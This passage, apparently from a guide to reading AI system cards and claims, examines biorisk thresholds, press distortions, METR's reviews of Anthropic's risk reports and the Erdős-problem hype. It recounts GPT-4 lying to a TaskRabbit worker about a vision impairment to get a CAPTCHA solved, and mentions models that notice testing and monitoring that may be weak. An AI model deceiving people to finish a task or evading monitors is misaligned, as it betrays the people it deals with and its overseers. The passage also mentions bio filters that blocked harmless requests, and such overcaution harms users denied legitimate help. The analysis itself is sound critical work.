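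The comparison with the threshold depends on judgement, because "significantly help" has no unit. Anthropic sets numerical limits for individual tests, but people have to weigh the tests against one another, and the company keeps some of its biological limits and results secret. Other developers' thresholds are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades cover written policies, and a company may do more or less than it wrote.

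### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test is one that any model above the threshold should pass, so failing it is evidence that the model is below. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually require trials with people, and most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

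| Finding | Typical evidence | Safeguards | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability shown | The model passes a rule-in test | Stronger | It has the ability, at least under test conditions |
| Ability ruled out | The model fails rule-out tests despite serious efforts to get its best performance | Unchanged | It probably lacks the ability |
| Neither | Results are mixed, or the tests are too weak to settle the matter | Stronger | The question is open |

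A company may apply stronger safeguards because tests showed that a model has a dangerous ability or because they couldn't rule it out, so readers can't tell from the safeguards alone whether anyone demonstrated the ability. Suppose a company releases a model without extra protection only if it is at least 95% sure that the model lacks the ability. It would then add protection if the probability that the model has the ability were anywhere from 5% to 100%.

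The third finding can also become more common because tests become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most of the publicly described multiple-choice biorisk tests. A test that every new model passes can't be used to rule anything out, so "cannot rule out" may reflect the quality of the tests as much as the danger of the model.

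Restating a system card's "we cannot rule it out" as "it can" overstates the finding, but "there is no evidence that it can" understates it, because mixed results usually include some worrying ones.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

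| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

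The error ranges support that judgement. Anthropic doesn't define the ± figures beside the scores, but the 95% range for Opus 4's ratio can be roughly calculated for each likely meaning. The range is about 1.8 to 3.6 if the figures are standard deviations among nine participants per group, about 1.4 to 4.4 if they are already 95% intervals, and about 0.8 to 7.6 if they are standard errors. All three ranges include the 2.8 limit, so with groups this small, a result of 2.53 could not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

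This trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 was above the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, could not have been reached either if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' scores. The only possible outcomes were therefore "acceptable" and "unclear".

Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. A written plan is weak evidence of how a real attempt would go, since an attacker would also need materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift.

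The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Limit | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17, one fewer than the previous model |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
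| Evading DNA-order screening | A complete working design for at least one pathogen | No complete design |
| Four laboratory-skills tests | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

A writer could accurately quote the 83% to make Opus 4 sound dangerous, or the 17 out of 33 to make it sound harmless. Anthropic considers the knowledge questions unreliable because people graded them by hand. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers.

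Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and it called the ASL-3 protections precautionary and provisional. When it announced them, it added that it might remove them if further testing put the model below the threshold. It also said that acting early would let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

### How the press retold the ASL-3 decision

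A Fortune (2025) article said a month later that models at this level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds and are powerful enough to pose significant risks." That turns the third finding into the first. Xataka On's headline, *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons*, went further. The trial measured how well people wrote plans with Opus 4's help, and nobody had tested whether the model could create a weapon.

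People other than journalists also inflated the claims. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's TIME exclusive, started from an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Kaplan said that a person could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." The article opened with would-be terrorists and pandemics, and further down quoted Kaplan as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Both statements are fair to the evidence if "might" is read as real uncertainty. But the first is more vivid, and a reader who stopped after three paragraphs would have missed the second.

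Some retellings leaned towards reassurance. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model Claude Opus 4* reported that the model had "not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls". This is close to Anthropic's wording but leaves out how near the trial result was to the limit. It also called ASL-3 the company's highest tier, although Anthropic had considered ASL-4 and ruled it out. The Stack, a technology news site, used one sentence to quote both the increased risk and the critical errors.

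Anthropic's own one-sentence summary of the decision also leaves out the uncertainty. Anthropic writes that it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, "requiring stronger safety protections". A reader could easily think that test results had required these protections, when they were required because the company could not rule the danger out.

### ChatGPT agent and the "High" rating

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent could operate a web browser, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI chose to treat the agent as High, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met this definition. Earlier models had already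 been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it, even if none looked important alone.

The test results were also mixed here. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat earlier models but scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On questions about unwritten practical knowledge, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts but below the experts' consensus answers. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score.

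The most striking improvement was on a test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. SecureBio had picked questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. They were well suited to testing whether the agent could do something new, but they exaggerate how much better it was in general. The score is also imprecise, because the standard error formula in the previous section gives four out of ten a 95% range of roughly 10% to 70%.

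OpenAI warns that its 95% intervals may be too narrow. It calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at each question while keeping the questions fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. METR's 95% intervals for time horizons include that uncertainty, so the two kinds of interval are not directly comparable.

Some of SecureBio's results probably understate the agent's ability, because the product seemed to malfunction during two of the tests. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chains of searches, and it scored below o3. Quoting those scores as a measure of the agent's ability would probably be misleading.

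The definition of High is about novices, but the card describes no controlled trial with novices. OpenAI instead asked seven experts to use the model for three to five hours each and judge whom it would help. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. OpenAI was not unusual in relying on experts. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's assessment of seven leading developers, lists a trial for only one, Anthropic.

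The headline on Beatrice Nolan's (2025) report for Fortune was that ChatGPT agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". The article explained the rating as meaning that the model "can provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors". But Nolan also quoted two OpenAI employees who contradicted this. Boaz Barak wrote that "we can't say for sure that this model can enable a novice", and Keren Gu wrote that the company lacked definitive evidence.

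Later versions changed the caveat itself. OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model *could* help. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that there was no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe harm, but that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts". This version presents the ability as established and says evidence is missing only that anyone has already used it to do harm. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) says in its text that the model "might raise" the risk, but its headline omits "might".

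*Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), kept the meaning in plain language. It explained that OpenAI believed there was a risk the agent could meaningfully help novices and was taking a precautionary approach.

Barak defended the decision by saying that releasing the model without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even without certainty. That is a good argument for precaution, since proof might not come until there is an attack. But precaution also has drawbacks. At launch, the biology filter on Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Fable 5 blocked many harmless requests, and Anthropic had to retrain it to allow them. A company that treats every unclear result as a danger will hinder a lot of legitimate research. If the press reports a company's ratings as findings, the company may also become reluctant to publish its doubts.

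Together, the two cards support the claim that these models gave some people better help with parts of a dangerous process than earlier models did. They don't support a conclusion about whether a novice could make a weapon with either model. They also cover old models, so they can't be used to answer that question for the models of late 2026.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

People treated an open question as answered in the biological cases and lost track of who had done what in a well-known story about GPT-4.

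OpenAI published GPT-4's system card in March 2023. Before the release, it had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC found it ineffective at these tasks on its own. The card also included a short example from the testing. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Researchers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

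ARC's fuller account, published afterwards, describes much more human involvement. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher operated the websites for it and passed text back and forth. The researcher also suggested TaskRabbit. The worker was a real person who was deceived, but the model had not found the site, opened an account or posted the job by itself.

Readers of the card could not have known most of this. Its few lines on the episode made GPT-4 the subject of nearly every verb, and the press did the same. According to Vice's headline, GPT-4 hired an unwitting worker by pretending to be a vision-impaired human. In later retellings, a model that wanted to get past a CAPTCHA went online and found someone to trick. These accounts usually left out the card's main finding, that GPT-4 was ineffective at acting autonomously, which fits the story poorly.

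GPT-4 composed the lie and wrote in its reasoning that the purpose was concealment, so just calling the episode staged would understate what the model did. The evidence is decent that GPT-4 wrote a deceptive message to a person when that helped with its task, but poor that it carried out a deceptive plan by itself. GPT-4 had human help in 2023, but by July 2025 ChatGPT agent could operate a browser without a researcher at the keyboard, so the correction to the GPT-4 story gives no reassurance about later models.

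For each verb in a card's anecdote, a reader can ask who performed the action. If the card doesn't make that clear, the evaluators may have published their own account, as ARC did.

### Cards that come late or not at all

Leaving out information can mislead readers as much as exaggeration. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and promoted its benchmark results. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April. For the first few weeks, people could read about the model's capabilities but not the results of Google's safety tests.

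In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other developers had committed to being open about how they assess risks and what part outsiders such as governments play. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5.

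Both sides had a point. The Seoul commitments set no deadline, so whether a delay of weeks broke them depends on how one reads a general promise of openness. Google had also called the March release experimental. But the public could use the model from that day, and a risk assessment is most useful before people start using the model. The letter is evidence that Google published late, but not that it skipped the tests or that the model was dangerous, and citing it for either of those claims overstates it.

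Developers sometimes release a model without a system card. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. Skipping the card may have been a reasonable way to save staff time, since GPT-4.1 wasn't the company's most capable model. But OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier, and outsiders had no published test results to check that decision against.

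Even a long card published promptly has gaps. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom gives the exact conditions of a test or lets readers see whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Many of them work for organisations that carry out such audits or might do so, which gives them an interest in more auditing. Their description still fits the cards above. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the ± figures exactly how uncertain the uplift trial's results were.

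Claims about safeguards need the same scrutiny as claims about abilities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the new filters it had announced with Opus 4 did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Conversations with contractors are a smaller risk than conversations with the public, but readers of the announcement could reasonably have assumed from "released under ASL-3" that the filters covered all use of the model.

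### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Besides system cards, which cover new models, Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which make a case for how much danger the company's models pose as a group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the period to 15 July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low six months earlier. Misaligned models pursue aims that their developer did not intend.

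In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right. Someone summarizing the review could say that independent experts confirmed Anthropic's conclusion, which would be true but incomplete.

But METR's reviewers reached the conclusion through different reasoning. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given how it trains and tests them, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The reviewers relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there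 were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long the conclusion will hold depends on why the risk is low. If it is low because training gives models good aims, it might stay low as they become more capable. If it is low because they aren't yet capable enough to do great damage, the conclusion weakens with every stronger model. "METR agrees that the risk is low" is therefore accurate for the models of July 2026 but a bad basis for a law meant to last ten years.

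METR states the review's limits at the top. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor edits after the company's comments and did not change its conclusions. Outsiders still can't know how Anthropic would have handled a harsher review.

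A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the risk that AI might speed up AI research itself. METR had much more access this time but also ran into more secrecy. It again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it thought the July models could plausibly have crossed already.

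METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a legitimate worry for a company that also wants to avoid a race. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, much as March and Simon described, but the disclosure makes them aware of this.

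METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. This is a criticism of the argument, so restating it as "METR found the risk was high" would be another form of the "cannot rule out" mistake.

### How the documents of late 2026 word uncertainty

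The August report uses degrees of likelihood, which give more detail than whether a threshold was met. It claims that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with one argument that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" and another that harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its list of limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and more often notice when they are being tested.

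The argument is more informative than a category but easier to distort. News coverage mostly reduced the section to one change, from "very low" to "low", and a person who quoted only "somewhat unlikely" would be presenting one part of the argument as its conclusion. Before repeating such a phrase, a reader should find the claim it belongs to and check whether the report attaches a probability to it. A reader should also check how each report defines its thresholds. Anthropic changed its definitions for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between the February and August reports, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in both.

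Most people will still start with a summary. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) was offering short model reports that it described as "distilled" from its technical assessments. The report for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, refers readers to section 8 of the full card for the model's capabilities. That reference is better than a number on its own, if readers follow it.

They should also check which version they are reading, because companies sometimes make important changes to these documents after publication. The list of changes at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that the company had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It had also used questions from the public test set, though the reported scores came from a separate set on which it had not trained. In one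 version of its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, while in another it claimed such a path only for improving on the alignment failures it had already identified. Two people could quote the same report accurately and disagree about what the company had promised, so a quotation from a card or risk report needs the version's date.

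## Comparing a launch statement with the researchers' own account

Many people hear of a new AI result from a launch post or an executive's message and never open the system card or the paper. A reader can check such a statement by comparing it with the first technical account by the people who did the work, marking every verb, number and condition that differs, and asking whether the difference would change what someone believes about the result. The reader can also check whom the statement credits, because people who helped the model tend to be left out, as they were in the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker.

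The earliest account may be only a researcher's post, with a fuller paper following weeks later. The post shows what the executive could have known at the time, and the paper gives a better idea of what happened.

### Ten Erdős problems in October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one "open" or "solved".

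In mid-October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he added that it had just "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others.

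Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote the post that drew criticism. He said the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", claimed progress on another 11, and wrote that all of them had "been open for decades", according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which Weil co-authored, gave a fuller account. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, the mathematicians who ran the search, wrote the relevant section.

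| Weil's words | The researchers' account | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5" | Two mathematicians had GPT-5 search for every problem listed as open, and checked what it found | The people disappeared |
| "found solutions" | Located previously published solutions | The verb became ambiguous |
| "10" | Ten entries, one of them the second half of a two-part problem | Almost nothing |
| "previously unsolved" | Not previously marked as solved on the website | A condition became a false statement |
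| "made progress on 11 others" | Reported other people's partial progress on ten, and corrected a misprint in another | The verb is wrong, and the number is one too high |
| "open for decades" | Listed as open on a site a few years old | False for problems solved decades ago |

The number, which is the easiest part to check, barely changed. Most of the distortion came from replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". A mathematician who knows the site would understand the first phrase as a description of Bloom's records, but anyone else would take the two phrases to mean the same thing. Problem 1043, for example, was listed as open even though Erdős and two colleagues published it in 1958 and Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961.

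Weil's post also left out how many problems the researchers had tried, a number that changes what "10 (!)" means to a reader. The site still listed 685 open problems at the end of October, so the search had covered roughly 700 and found full solutions to about 1.5% of them. Most of the others probably had no published solution to find, so the search didn't necessarily fail on them.

### Corrections that went too far

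Some of the people who corrected Weil made GPT-5 sound less capable than it had been. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Landymore compared the result to copying someone else's homework in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. But the researchers had asked the model for references, and it provided them.

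The searches were harder than that suggests. Pommerenke's answer to problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated and explained. The paper that settles problem 515 doesn't mention Erdős or his question, and it proves a more general result in different vocabulary. For problem 750, the literature had only a partial result. A published theorem guaranteed a large subgraph whose points split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 supplied a missing step by identifying the larger group as the kind of set Erdős had asked about, which is easy but not something a search engine would have done.

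Bubeck and colleagues credit GPT-5 with more than finding old papers. They say it also contributed a new idea on problem 848, and the mathematicians settled the problem by combining that idea with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.

Olson's phrase does fit another episode in the same paper. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code, and after several wrong arguments it gave them an elegant proof. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned Alon, though a fresh query later found his paper.

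Even the wording of Bloom's correction changed when it was reported. He had called the posts a "misrepresentation", but The Decoder quoted him as saying "misinterpretation", which would put the fault with readers. Bloom also gave the model credit. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes him as saying that its literature search was "already useful and impressive enough".

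### Solutions that were new

Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price made the same mistake at Christmas, when they announced that a model had solved problem 333 by itself. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site found that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

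Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, still mainly through literature search. A database of attempts put the success rate at one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that successes go viral while people rarely publish failures. Even an accurate list of solved problems therefore can't show how often a model succeeds.

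*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports results on a set of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty, and five AI models each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Quoting that result as "AI fails 97% of the time" would leave out that no human had solved any of the 68 either. In the same month, OpenAI announced that Astra had made ten mathematical advances. A reader needs both results, because the announcement shows what the model can sometimes do and the paper shows how often it succeeds on a fixed set of very hard problems.

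### The unit distance result of May 2026

Nine dots in a straight line can form eight pairs exactly an inch apart, and nine in a three-by-three grid can form twelve. In 1946 Erdős asked how the largest possible number of such pairs grows with the number of points, *n*. In a carefully scaled grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. It is about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

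On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction places *n* points so that at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs are one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. Erdős's grid comes from the whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. The model replaced that number system with a sequence of increasingly large ones containing far more elements of length one, then projected the resulting high-dimensional lattice onto the plane.

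This time the technical account came out on the same day as the announcement. OpenAI published the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning and a companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Bloom, had called Weil's post a misrepresentation seven months earlier. Readers can compare the important words in the announcement with the paper.

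The evidence supports the word "disproved". The nine researchers give their own shorter proof, based on the model's. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version, which has 14,831 lines in the proof-checking language Lean and assumes two older published theorems.

The announcement's use of "autonomously" is mostly accurate. According to a footnote in the companion paper, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't say in the announcement how many it failed to solve. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

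"Solved" needs qualifying, because the model settled Erdős's conjecture but not his original question about the true growth rate. Will Sawin, one of the nine, showed that δ can be 0.014, and the best upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to *n*^(4/3), so the true rate is somewhere between the two.

Credit to earlier work is the weakest part. Alon and colleagues trace crucial ideas to earlier number theorists. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, told Scientific American that a person who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice. She also thought the assembled experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same amount of time looking. That may be true, but mathematicians had 80 years to look for one.

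OpenAI's claim was much larger and much better supported than in October. The announcement also kept some of its reviewers' hedges, including Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof teaches us anything new about the problem. It went beyond its evidence only near the end, where it extended the lesson to biology, engineering and medicine. Long, coherent reasoning would be useful in those fields, but a geometry proof doesn't test it there.

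### Navier–Stokes and what a proof checker can settle

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the solutions can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

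A computer has checked the proof, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's word that it is correct, but the rest of the claim still needs careful reading. "With a smooth outside force" is a condition that the official statement of the problem allows. It still matters because in November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no force. "In 88 hours" refers to elapsed time, and if all the agents ran throughout, they used about a hundred years of machine time in total.

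A proof checker also can't establish who had an idea first. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The claim that "an AI solved it" is therefore only partly settled, because they still dispute how much the AI's solution depended on the work of people outside the company.

### The launch of GPT-5

Most launch statements are unproven. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". The closest thing to a technical source for this claim is GPQA, a science benchmark often described as "PhD-level". Zhang, Blodgett and Markl point out in *A natural language interface for everyday life* (2026) that a PhD has little to do with answering exam questions.

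The researchers' account describes multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that PhD holders find hard, while the launch statement describes a conversation with an expert in "anything". Epoch AI's rerun confirmed the score, which was well above the experts' average on the full benchmark, so "PhD-level" may even have understated the model's performance on this narrow kind of question.

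The launch broadcast also contained two badly drawn charts, one that flattered GPT-5 and one that overstated how often it deceived users. On the first, which showed a coding benchmark, the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, at 52.8%, was taller than the bar for the older model o3, at 69.1%. Altman publicly called this chart a "mega chart screwup". The second showed how often models deceived users about coding tasks. It gave GPT-5 a rate of 50%, slightly worse than o3's, but drew GPT-5's bar shorter. OpenAI's written launch post, which was the place to check both charts, put the rate at 16.5%. Carelessness is a better explanation than a deliberate attempt to oversell GPT-5, because someone trying to oversell it would hardly have tripled its deception rate.

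### "AI is writing 90 percent of the code"

A forecast can't be compared with a result until its deadline, so the first step is to establish exactly what was predicted. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York about a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of the code, but that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions.

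People who repeated Amodei's prediction often dropped the last part, which made it sound like a forecast that programmers would soon have nothing to do. Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. The latest date that fits his prediction is 10 September 2025.

| Way to measure it | Evidence from around the deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All new code everywhere | No direct count, but Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in October that AI generated nearly half of its code | Almost certainly false |
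| Code at Anthropic | Amodei said in October that 90% was true there and at some client companies | Possibly true for some teams; no published count |
| Share of programming work | Specifying, reviewing and testing don't show up in a count of lines | Not what he forecast |

The first reading is the natural one, since Amodei was speaking to a general audience about "the code", and on that reading the forecast failed. The second is more favorable to the forecast but depends on the company's own claims. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune a company-wide range of 70 to 90%, so it is doubtful that the figure was a firm 90% the previous autumn. The percentage also depends on how code is counted. If lines are counted, a thousand lines of routine tests written by a model count for far more than one line that an engineer fixes after a day's thought.

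By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei was therefore right about the direction and roughly right about companies like his own, but too early about everyone else. It is fair to say the forecast was wrong at its deadline, but that is a poor reason to think that AI writes little code now.

### Why executives overstate

Critics usually blame money first, because AI companies depend on enormous investments and a striking claim helps attract investors, customers and staff. If a company checks its modest claims carefully and rushes out its exciting ones, its public statements will tend toward exaggeration even if every speaker is honest. The "PhD-level" line fits this explanation well, because OpenAI prepared it for a product launch and no test could clearly refute it. Weil's post fits less well, because the website's owner could refute it within hours.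 He did, and Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival Google DeepMind, then called the episode "embarrassing". But Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, notes that 100,000 people viewed a post on the subject by Bubeck, and a correction may reach far fewer.

Executives may also believe what they say because they have seen models that the public hasn't. Bubeck and colleagues describe an example in which Bubeck tested models on a result from a recent paper about how large the steps of a standard optimisation method can be. The paper's first version proved the result for steps up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function's slope can change, and a revised version raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, the best possible. Given only the first version, GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/*L*. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, reached 1.75/*L* without being shown the paper. Someone who has watched that happen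 won't find the idea of a model solving ten Erdős problems absurd, and seven months later an OpenAI model solved a far more important one. This explanation fits Amodei's forecast best, since he seems to describe his own company and extend that description to the rest of the world.

Even if Weil was sincere, his post was about GPT-5, and what a different model did in May 2026 doesn't make it true. An executive may be thinking of a system that customers can't use, as with o3's score on FrontierMath.

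The third explanation is that people accidentally lose details when they repeat a claim. Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks, Sellke wrote "listed as open", and Weil wrote "previously unsolved". Each version resembles the one before. Barreto also confused "open" with "unsolved", and he had no company to promote, though he did have a first to claim. However, accidents should also make models sound worse, and executives' mistakes mostly make them sound better. Selection may account for some of that, because few people would post or notice an accidental understatement. Weil's "(!)" also shows he knew the claim was remarkable, so he had reason to ask Sellke before posting.

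Misunderstanding plausibly explains Weil's post, but it can't excuse Bubeck. As The Decoder points out, he knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Bubeck later said that he had never meant to suggest the model was discovering new results, and that the moment called for "a more serious tone". Marcus says he knows nobody who believes Bubeck. But Bubeck had plainly stated days earlier that problem 339 was already solved, which would be odd if he planned to hide it. Poor wording by an enthusiast seems more likely than deceit, and the company's incentives would explain why nobody stopped to reread it.

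### What the talk does, true or not

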